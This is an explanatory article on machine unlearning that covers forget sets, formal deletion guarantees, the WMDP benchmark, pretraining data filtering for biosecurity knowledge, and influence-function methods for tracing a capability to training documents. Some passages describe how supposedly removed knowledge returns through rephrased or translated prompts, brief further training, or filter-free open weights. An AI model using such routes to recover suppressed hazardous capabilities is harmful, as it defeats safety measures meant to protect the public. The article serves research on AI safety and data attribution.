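# Identifying every training document responsible for a hazardous capability

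## What is a forget set, and why does a deletion guarantee depend on it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A person may ask a company to delete their data, or a safety team may want a model that cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. Many methods start from a list of training data to remove, called the forget set. To remove a dangerous skill, someone has to find the documents responsible for it in a corpus of billions, and a proof that the deletion worked covers only the documents in the forget set.

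*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) defines a language model as a statistical model that assigns a probability to a sequence of words. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) very slightly to make the actual word more likely. For large models, the software repeats this over trillions of words. Each document contributes many tiny shifts, on top of the shifts from all the others.

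Models memorize some passages verbatim, and an attacker can get a model to recite them. But most of what a model learns from a document is more diffuse, and nobody can identify the parameters that hold it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) therefore contrasts models with databases. An engineer can delete a row from a database, but removing a document from a model requires removing it from the corpus and training a new model on what remains.

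The retain set is the training data left after removing the forget set. The term also refers to a sample of that data, which some methods use to protect a model's other abilities. Researchers call retraining on the retain set the "gold standard", but at the size of current models it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods try to get nearly the same result at lower cost.

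### The guarantee

Write A for the training algorithm, D for the corpus and F for the forget set, so that A(D∖F) is the model that comes out of training on everything except F. Training involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents, so A(D∖F) is really a spread of possible models, each with some probability. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure returns. The usual guarantee, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from a 2021 paper by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, requires two inequalities to hold for every set R of possible models:

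Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the deletion is exact. If ε is 0.1, the probability that a model has any given property under one distribution is at most about 1.105 times its probability under the other, plus the small allowance δ.

Exact deletion is hard at scale. One established technique splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one sub-model, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) judges its overhead prohibitive for large language models. Exact deletion is possible under narrower conditions. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded a further round of training on an existing model in full detail, deleted a random 5 per cent of the examples, and replayed the rest. All 2,775,208,960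 numbers in the result matched those of a separately run reference. This method requires detailed records and a clean checkpoint from the original run, and the replay can take nearly as much computation as the whole run when the deleted examples are scattered through the training order.

The guarantee's target is the model trained without F, which depends on F, the training recipe and the rest of the corpus. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran the same unlearning procedure on each. The drop in accuracy that unlearning caused on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20 per cent between orders, so the target is well defined only once the training recipe is fixed. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that two corpora can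 yield the same trained model but very different retrained models when the same F is removed from each, so a procedure given only the trained model and F cannot match both retrained models.

A and D already exist when someone requests a deletion, but someone still has to choose F. The two inequalities don't test whether F is a good choice. The guarantee is well defined for any F, including Abdullah X's random 5 per cent.

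### Ninety documents out of a hundred

Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus relate to some dangerous laboratory procedure, and that any ten of them are enough for a model to learn it. The developer finds 90 and uses them as the forget set, and the deletion is perfect, with ε and δ both zero. But the retrained model that serves as the reference was still trained on the other ten documents, so it learned the procedure. The model that the developer releases, along with a proof of deletion, therefore has the same capability.

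If the forget set is incomplete, the guarantee can require that the unlearned model probably keeps the skill. Let R be the set of models that pass some test of the skill. Suppose the search found 90 of the 100 responsible documents, and retraining without those 90 produces a model in R 95 times in 100. With ε at 0.1 and δ negligible, the first inequality means the unlearned model must pass with probability at least 0.95 divided by e^0.1, or about 86 per cent. If the search had instead found all 100, and retraining without them produced a passing model one time in 100, the second inequality would cap the unlearned model's chance of passing at about 1.1 per cent. The theorem and ε are the same in both cases, and the bounds differ only because the forget set in the second case includes the other ten documents.

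Defenders of the definition accept this, though it can look like a defect. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the proper use of the word "unlearning", that if the retrained model has a capability, a correct procedure should leave that capability intact.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case close to the example. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web text and collected the 50-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) that each model could complete word for word. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598 of them. The researchers deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained again from scratch, but the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. When they searched the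 corpus for the sources of a few of these, they found near-duplicates every time, which the exact-match filter had missed. A much stricter filter, which removed any window of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, lowered the figure to about 1 per cent but also removed some 31 per cent of the corpus. Much of what the models could still complete was pattern-following, such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment concerns recitation, which is narrower than skill. But because the researchers used the gold standard of retraining from scratch, the remaining completions reflect an incomplete deletion list and not an approximate deletion method.

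### Records, outputs and capabilities

"Make the model forget X" can mean at least three things. A novelist whose book was added to the corpus without permission may want it removed, whatever the model does afterwards. A woman whose phone number appears in a chatbot's answers wants that output to stop, and may not care what remains in the parameters. A government worried about nerve agents wants the model to be unable to help, however the user words the request. This last demand concerns a capability, which is what a model can do across a range of tasks rather than one answer it gives.

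The deletion guarantee satisfies the novelist, and much of Bogen and colleagues' argument is that people expect it to satisfy the others too. They distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs and argue that neither can substitute for the other. A filter or a trained refusal may hide the phone number while the model still holds it. Removing data also puts no firm limit on what a model can produce, because models generalise. A model that has seen many phone numbers may generate the deleted one. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces something that looks very much like him. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

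Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate how hard it is to decide how much a developer should remove. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave pictures of children in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. A person has to choose a boundary somewhere between these extremes, because it can't be derived mathematically.

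A capability is harder to define than an output because no fixed set of questions covers all of it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses every problem in that dataset would pass a test on those problems, but the solutions still influence it if it solves other hard problems better than it would have without them. Yoon and colleagues therefore want to test the model on new tasks and compare its results with those of a model retrained without the solutions.

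They grant that for many products it is enough if the system does not answer. But rephrasing the question, asking it in another language, or training the model a little further often recovers supposedly forgotten content. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters against some of this, but anyone who downloads an open model's parameters can run it without filters.

### Untraining and unlearning

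Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for two of these aims. Untraining undoes the effect of having trained on the particular examples in F, and its target is A(D∖F), exactly as in the guarantee above. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or body of knowledge of which F is a sample. If F_full stands for every example in D that carries the behaviour, the target becomes A(D∖F_full). The two tasks coincide when F contains all of F_full. (Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the first task, which is nearly the reverse. In ordinary use the word covers both.)

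A corpus of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the corpus, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star, including those outside the forget set.

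Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score explains the difference. It is the probability that a model gets an example right when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. For a circle the score is close to zero. If F contains only documents with scores this low, untraining can leave the model as it is, while unlearning may call for drastic changes. Training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can alter the result, is an extreme case. Such a model already meets the guarantee for the deletion of any single record without being changed, and it may still be highly skilled. For k records the bound weakens from ε to kε.

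A test suited to one task can therefore mislead about the other. Auditors of privacy deletions often run a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. The attack could fail to detect any of the 90 listed laboratory documents while the model could still describe the procedure it learned from the other ten.

For a dangerous skill, people want unlearning in the narrower sense, where they supply a representative sample and the method extends the removal to the rest. But they lose the proof, because stating the inequalities for F_full requires specifying what F_full contains, which Triantafillou and colleagues concede may be impossible in practice. A sample also doesn't determine which behaviour it represents. Ninety papers on making a virus more transmissible are also examples of virology and of academic English. Some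 general abilities may have no natural F_full at all.

### Why privacy requests come with a list

Research on deletion developed around privacy law, especially the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In that setting, the deletion request usually identifies the forget set. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives typical cases: a user of a face recognition system invokes the right to be forgotten, or a customer asks a company to delete a chat history. The company finds F by looking up the account. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion rules tend to define their scope in this way, by reference to something like the data tied to a user account.

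The forget set can also be unclear when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. Training corpora are seldom sorted by the person each item concerns, and a request to remove someone's pictures may or may not cover family photographs, or a street scene with their face in the background. People also can't see what a model has memorised about them, so their requests may leave some of it out. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented authors and then had it unlearn only some of the facts about each. The average probability it gave to the right answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the requested facts. For the omitted facts about the same people it fell only to 0.624, hardly further than for facts about unrelated people (0.658), so unlearning some facts about a person had little extra effect on the others. Still, a person asking for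 deletion can at least give a name, which narrows the search.

A request to remove a dangerous skill specifies only the skill. No identifier, such as an account number, links the documents that taught it, and many of them may look harmless. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a model without high school chemistry. So before the search begins, someone has to decide, for example, whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Yoon and colleagues call this a policy choice, which cannot be settled from the training data.

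Many teams skip the search. They work on a large model that someone else trained, without access to its corpus, and assemble a forget set from whatever texts on the subject they can get. Triantafillou and colleagues observe in a footnote that such texts may never have been in the training data. If no document in F is in D, the formal guarantee requires no unlearning, because D∖F equals D and a developer can satisfy both inequalities by returning the original model unchanged.

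## How are forget sets for dangerous knowledge made, and what do they miss?

Teams that work without the training corpus often take their forget set from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put the cost of writing its 4,157 questions at more than $200,000. (The version in common use has 3,668, the count in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026).)

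A public test can't contain real weapons instructions, so the questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge tested in place of the dangerous kind. The writers chose precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. For example, published research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, although both sets came from the same writing process and so reflect the same assumptions about which knowledge is dangerous.

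The biology forget set consists of papers that the question writers used from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firmware extraction". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and they kept only those that scored at least 9. They instructed the model to reject textbooks and general information that didn't contain enough detail to carry out an attack. The forget set therefore leaves out a passage that teaches half of a technique, even if another passage teaches the other half. They didn't try unlearning for chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

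Li and colleagues treated these texts as a sample and wanted a method that would extend the forgetting to the whole subject. On Zephyr-7B, a model that others had trained, their method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. It also cut accuracy on a general virology test from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, so the model lost introductory material that they had wanted to keep. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) points out that the corpora hold only fragments of each article, though in its experiments unlearning worked about as well with up to 30 per cent of the forget text hidden. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP texts as its forget set, with Wikipedia text as its retain set.

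### Searching a whole corpus

A developer who holds the corpus can start a search from such a sample. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, then trained models from scratch without the documents they found. Their study is therefore a retraining ablation, which shows directly what a model can't do when certain data is missing.

The researchers began with the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set and reserved some for testing. They used a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from the remaining 15,231 papers. In a second pass, they removed any term the model classified as irrelevant to biological risk. They also required that at least 40 per cent of a term's occurrences across the WMDP papers and a set of general biology papers come from the WMDP papers. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms, ranging from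 narrow ones such as "infectious laryngotracheitis virus" to broad ones such as "bioinformatics".

Software then flagged every document in the corpus that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of some 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. In the full pipeline, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and returns those it classifies as safe to the corpus. The researchers trained it on the WMDP papers, on versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, on general biology papers, and on web pages labelled by a language model. Even with the classifier running throughout, the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

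The "strong filter" deletes everything the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It does so in the main training run and in a shorter final stage with more scientific text, where it removed 9.36 per cent of documents. The "weak filter" uses the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

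| Accuracy (per cent) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, questions hard to guess | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The second row leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the third row, the researchers never show the model the options together, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability. On this test, the strong filter lowered the score to chance.

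O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on the WMDP papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. If the knowledge had only been suppressed in the filtered models, brief training should have restored it.

But slow relearning can have other causes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the same models that rescaled some of the strongly filtered model's internal weights without changing its outputs. After 293 updates, the rescaled model reached 69.3 per cent training accuracy, compared with 58.5 without rescaling and 68.9 for the unfiltered model. The gap in relearning speed therefore depended partly on how the weights were scaled,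 so it doesn't cleanly measure how much information the filter removed. The paper also notes that harmless data can still support a harmful task after complete filtering.

### Did the filter find everything?

O'Brien and colleagues take the near-chance scores as a sign that their filter had sufficiently high recall (the share of all relevant documents that a search finds). But recall can be high enough to produce such scores without being complete. In the earlier example, any ten of 100 laboratory documents were enough to teach a procedure. If a search finds 91 of them, the nine left in the corpus are too few to teach it, so the retrained model fails the test even though the list is incomplete.

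They also measured the blocklist's recall on labelled documents, which was about 98 per cent. The relevant documents in that test were WMDP papers kept out of the keyword step, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages. The web pages came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so this part of the test couldn't reveal pages it had missed. They acknowledge that they never measured accuracy on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would be too hard.

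Li and colleagues wrote the questions from a collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from the same collection and used the questions to test the filter, so the test can miss the same material as the filter. For example, the blocklist would let through a forum thread that explains a relevant technique in everyday words, and if the technique lay outside the benchmark's six topics, no question would show that the model had learned it. The low scores are good evidence that the filter removed most of what the questions cover, but much weaker evidence that it removed knowledge of biological weapons in general.

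The filter also removed many documents unrelated to the skill, because the researchers preferred false alarms to misses. On the labelled test that included web pages, the blocklist's precision (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) was 44 per cent. The deleted documents included articles on the economic effects of COVID-19 and an item about drought monitoring. When the researchers used the classifier in both training stages, which returned many flagged documents to the corpus, the model scored 35.3 per cent on the hard-to-guess questions and 25.7 per cent with the options hidden, close to the strong filter's scores. The experiment found a set of documents whose removal eliminated most of the tested knowledge, but it couldn't show which of the 34.5 million documents that knowledge came from.

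It's also unclear why the filtered model still scores 35 per cent on the hard-to-guess questions. Some relevant documents may have slipped through the filter, or ordinary biology may be enough to answer some of the questions. The model may also be guessing well. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set of questions, which is higher than the filtered model's score. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them.

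Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, can define the forget set by biological category. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. A category is much easier to apply than a topic, but it may not match the data that produces the capability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple predictor using Evo 2's internal activity could estimate the virulence of influenza A variants in 332 examples after training on 37 others. It did 77 per cent better than a predictor using a general language model's activity. Either the filter missed some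 viral data or the model learned something transferable from other organisms. The second would be harder to fix, because there would be no viral genomes left to remove.

### Forget sets written by a language model

Expert collections are slow and expensive to make, and may not exist for a new danger. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a forget set from only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". They had GPT-4o-mini divide the subject into ten subfields and write 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four levels of reader, from primary school to PhD. The model then wrote five textbook chapters for each of the 800 bullet points, and the 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

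Results on the WMDP biology questions depended on the model. With the method that Li and colleagues' later work calls RMU, the synthetic textbook lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67.5 to 30.9 per cent, the same as the expert collection. On Llama 3, the textbook lowered accuracy from 71.0 to 49.2 per cent, while the expert papers lowered it to 27.8. The expert papers had an advantage because the questions came from them. For knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, the synthetic textbook did better than excerpts from the books. With RMU on Llama 3, the textbook lowered accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 75.6 to 26.2 per cent, while the excerpts lowered it to 36.8. The excerpts also reduced the model's score on a school mathematics test from 75.3 to 20.6 per cent, while the textbook left it at 73.3.

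Mistral and Llama can't have learned anything from sentences that GPT-4o-mini had just written. The sentences still worked as a forget set because these methods use text to bring up a subject and then disrupt how the model handles it. The success of a forget set is therefore not evidence that its contents caused the capability.

*From Domains to Instances* (2026) makes this change of purpose explicit by separating the "real" forget set, made of training samples, from an "ideal" one that adds paraphrases and logical consequences, whether or not they occur in the corpus. The ideal set better describes the knowledge to remove, but it can't be used to identify which training documents were responsible.

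A large synthetic set doesn't necessarily match what the model learned, either. In the experiment with invented authors in *Confess What You Know*, the researchers knew which 400 question-and-answer pairs had taught the model about 20 of them. One standard way of generating a forget set produced 4,000 pairs, but the set's F1 score, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.195. A different generated set improved when the researchers cut it from 757 pairs to 300 by removing those whose answers the model didn't reliably reproduce. But *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) found that unlearning was weaker when sets covered less of what a model knew about a person or thing.

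### The footprint of a song

Most unlearning research takes the forget set as given and compares unlearning methods. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of forget set itself. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The task is to stop a model reciting 50 chosen works while preserving its other abilities, including reciting the remaining works and answering factual questions about the chosen ones.

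A work's corpus footprint is the set of documents and passages that could support a recitation of it. The words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" turned up in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, including lyrics sites, a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A footprint can be older than the work. "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, came out after the corpus was assembled, but about 20 per cent of its words fall in sequences of seven or more words that the corpus already contained, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. These counts rely on exact matches, so they miss paraphrases and translations, and they can't show which documents the model learned from.

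To measure recitation, Jha and colleagues split each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. They counted a window as extractable if the model, given the first half, assigned a probability of at least one in 1,000 to the exact second half. They then searched large corpora for text resembling the 50 works, built a forget set from the results, and ran an unlearning method called SimNPO.

One search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Using the documents it found as the forget set reduced extractable windows by 21.4 per cent in the requested works and 23.4 per cent in the works meant to stay, averaged over six models. A BM25 search of a second corpus and an exact-match search did no better. When the researchers instead put the requested text itself in the forget set, the reduction rose to 99.4 per cent in the requested works, but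 it also rose to 86.3 per cent in the works meant to stay, and accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by an average of 15.9 percentage points.

The unlearning method contributed as much to the weak first result as the search did. On three of the models, the same BM25 forget sets gave 10.5 per cent suppression with SimNPO and 98.2 per cent with another method, UNDIAL. But UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5 per cent of the extractable windows in the works the models were meant to retain.

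Jha and colleagues suspect that performance on different songs drops together because the songs share supporting text in the corpus. But the models may simply have become worse at lyrics in general, because the retain set was Wikipedia text and contained no lyrics. They also searched only the Olmo models' corpora, which only partly stand in for the real training data of the other four models. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they did not retrain a model without the documents they found, so their results can't distinguish a poor forget set from a poor unlearning method.

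### From songs to skills

Still, the footprint suggests that deleting a skill's obvious sources may not be enough to remove the skill. Copies, excerpts and discussions of a laboratory manual may be in places where nobody would think to look. CleanSlate judges a forget set by what the resulting model can and can't do, and this test also applies directly to skills.

Search methods for song lyrics work less well for dangerous knowledge. Someone looking for a song has the exact words and can measure how much of the text a search has covered. A skill has no official text, and two documents can teach the same technique without sharing a phrase. However, virology protocols are rarely quoted in unrelated documents, as lyrics often are. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, unlike a tendency such as rudeness, which a model can pick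 up almost anywhere. If they are right, a dangerous skill may depend on fewer documents than a famous song's lyrics do, but those documents will be harder to recognise.

Some of the training documents responsible for a hazardous capability may not be about the dangerous subject. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared forget sets of 236 examples each. Some sets held only the facts to be forgotten, while others included facts from which the model could infer them. The second kind removed the target knowledge more thoroughly with all five unlearning methods, but it also somewhat degraded related knowledge. A search by topic would tend to produce the first kind of set.

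Keyword lists, classifiers and text retrieval all select documents by their content, which is only a proxy for their effect on the model. A paper on bird flu may have added nothing the model hadn't already learned elsewhere, while an ordinary guide to cell culture may have been decisive for the hazardous capability. Influence estimates, such as those that *Bergson* (2026) computes for biosecurity knowledge in one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, are attempts to measure that effect directly.

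## How is influence measured for a single answer and for a whole capability?

The most exact way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to train the model from scratch twice, once on the whole corpus and once without that document. A researcher chooses a number f that describes the answer, such as the log probability the model gives it, and compares f between the two models. If f drops from −1.0 to −1.5 when the document is removed, the document's influence on that answer is 0.5. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as the true influence in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. But using this method to rank the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take 410 million retrained models, and several times as many to average out the randomness in each run.

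Training-data attribution estimates these differences without retraining for every document. Many methods estimate the effect of slightly changing a document's weight instead of removing it, because calculus can handle small changes. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a whole mixture of data are different experiments, so an estimate for one may not hold for another. Testing a forget set means removing documents, often thousands at once.

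### The influence function

Suppose the corpus has N examples, z₁ to z_N. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the text of z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss J as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one example, x, gets a little extra weight ε, the best parameters, θ*(ε), minimise J(θ) + ε L(x, θ). Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of x, and setting it to −1/N removes x.

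At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter, then

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(x, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(x, θ*) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the response of the parameters gives

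dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The last step is the chain rule. The response of f is the gradient of f multiplied by the response of the parameters:

I_f(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Removing x changes f by about −I_f(x)/N. I_f is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. Training on x pushes the parameters along −∇L(x, θ*), and ∇f is the direction that raises f most steeply. The factor H⁻¹ enlarges the push in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the corpus hardly constrains the parameters there.

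A model with one parameter, θ, can test the formula's accuracy. Suppose the training data is 100 numbers with an average of 50, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the average, H is 1, and f can be θ itself. For x = 149, the gradient of the loss is 50 − 149 = −99, so the influence is 99, and the formula predicts that removing this number lowers the average by 0.99. The true drop is 1. If ten of the numbers are 149, the predictions for removing all ten add up to a drop of 9.9, but the true drop is 11. The formula is a linear approximation around the original corpus, so its error grows with the amount removed.

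### Large models

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique lowest point, a condition neural networks don't meet. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, explain that the networks' Hessians have no inverse and that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to H with no negative curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, called damping, that makes the sum invertible.

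Grosse and colleagues explain that, after this repair, the formula instead estimates how the finished model would change if x were given more weight while a penalty kept the parameters and outputs close to their present values. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a skill depends on such a reorganisation, the documents that triggered it may get low scores.

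G is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds the block from one 1,000-by-1,000 table describing the layer's inputs and another describing the gradients at its outputs, then fits a million scale factors to correct the result. This leaves three million numbers to store and makes the block easy to invert. With EK-FAC, they computed influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters, though they included only the weights in one type of layer.

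Kreer and colleagues avoid using the Hessian. They randomly perturb the finished model's parameters many times, each time recording the loss on each training example and on the query (the prompt and answer under study). If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example influences the query. The method needs no heavy computation to set up, but each perturbed copy has to process all the training examples under consideration.

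Even with EK-FAC, measuring influence requires computing ∇L(x, θ*) for every document that might matter. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for the whole corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every query. They tried two ways to reduce the computation. First, they picked the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query and scored only those. This takes little compute, but it misses influential text that uses different words, as do keyword searches for forget sets. Second, they compressed the gradients of many queries and held hundreds of them in memory, so that one pass through the training data served them all. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they say they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

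Random projection is another way to save memory. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the products used in the influence formula. A researcher can store these lists and reuse them for later queries, but computing them still takes a pass through the documents.

### Predicting the results of retraining

Attribution can also start from retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained models on many random subsets of a training set and recorded each model's output on a chosen example. They fitted a linear regression to predict that output from which training examples were in the subset. Each training example gets a coefficient, and the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' coefficients. The method needs no Hessian, but accurate coefficients may take tens or hundreds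 of thousands of training runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses the same idea to test any attribution method. Researchers draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and train a model on each. They measure f for each model and predict it by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured values, which compares their rankings, and it is usually averaged over many queries. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If four subsets have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and measured ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, the score is 0.8.

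Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, imitates datamodels but needs only a handful of trained models. It approximates the network with a simpler model that is linear in the network's gradients, reduces the dimension of those gradients by random projection, and applies a standard formula for the effect of leaving out one example. On an image classifier and a small language model, it matched the accuracy of datamodels and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that the linear approximation distorts the scores considerably but still separates very influential examples from uninfluential ones, although projecting the gradients onto too few dimensions can destroy that separation.

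*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence exactly. It starts from the final value of f and works backwards through every update of the training run, adding up how much a small change in each example's weight would have affected f. The result applies to one model, with its random starting values and data order held fixed. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

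But each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. The Gemma scores also cover only the data from the further training, and most of a model's scientific knowledge comes from pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 updates on an 86-million-parameter model, the intermediate numbers grew until 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers removed the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.17 to 0.22, not clearly better than chance. Over windows of 100 updates in a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. So the exact method works over short stretches of training, but a dangerous skill may take the whole run to form.

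A high LDS is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test removes random subsets, whereas a forget set is a targeted selection of documents whose effects probably interact. MAGIC's scores got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent. The LDS compares only rankings, so a method can score 1 while getting the size of every effect wrong.

### Influence and support

People who ask where an answer came from often want a document that backs it up. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier study how to rank the documents in a corpus by how well they support a model's response. They wrote 3,537 articles about invented subjects so that the right source for each answer would be known. Such a ranking is useful for checking facts, but a supporting document may not have affected the model. If 50 encyclopaedias give the boiling point of ethanol, each supports the answer,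 but removing any one from the training data would change almost nothing.

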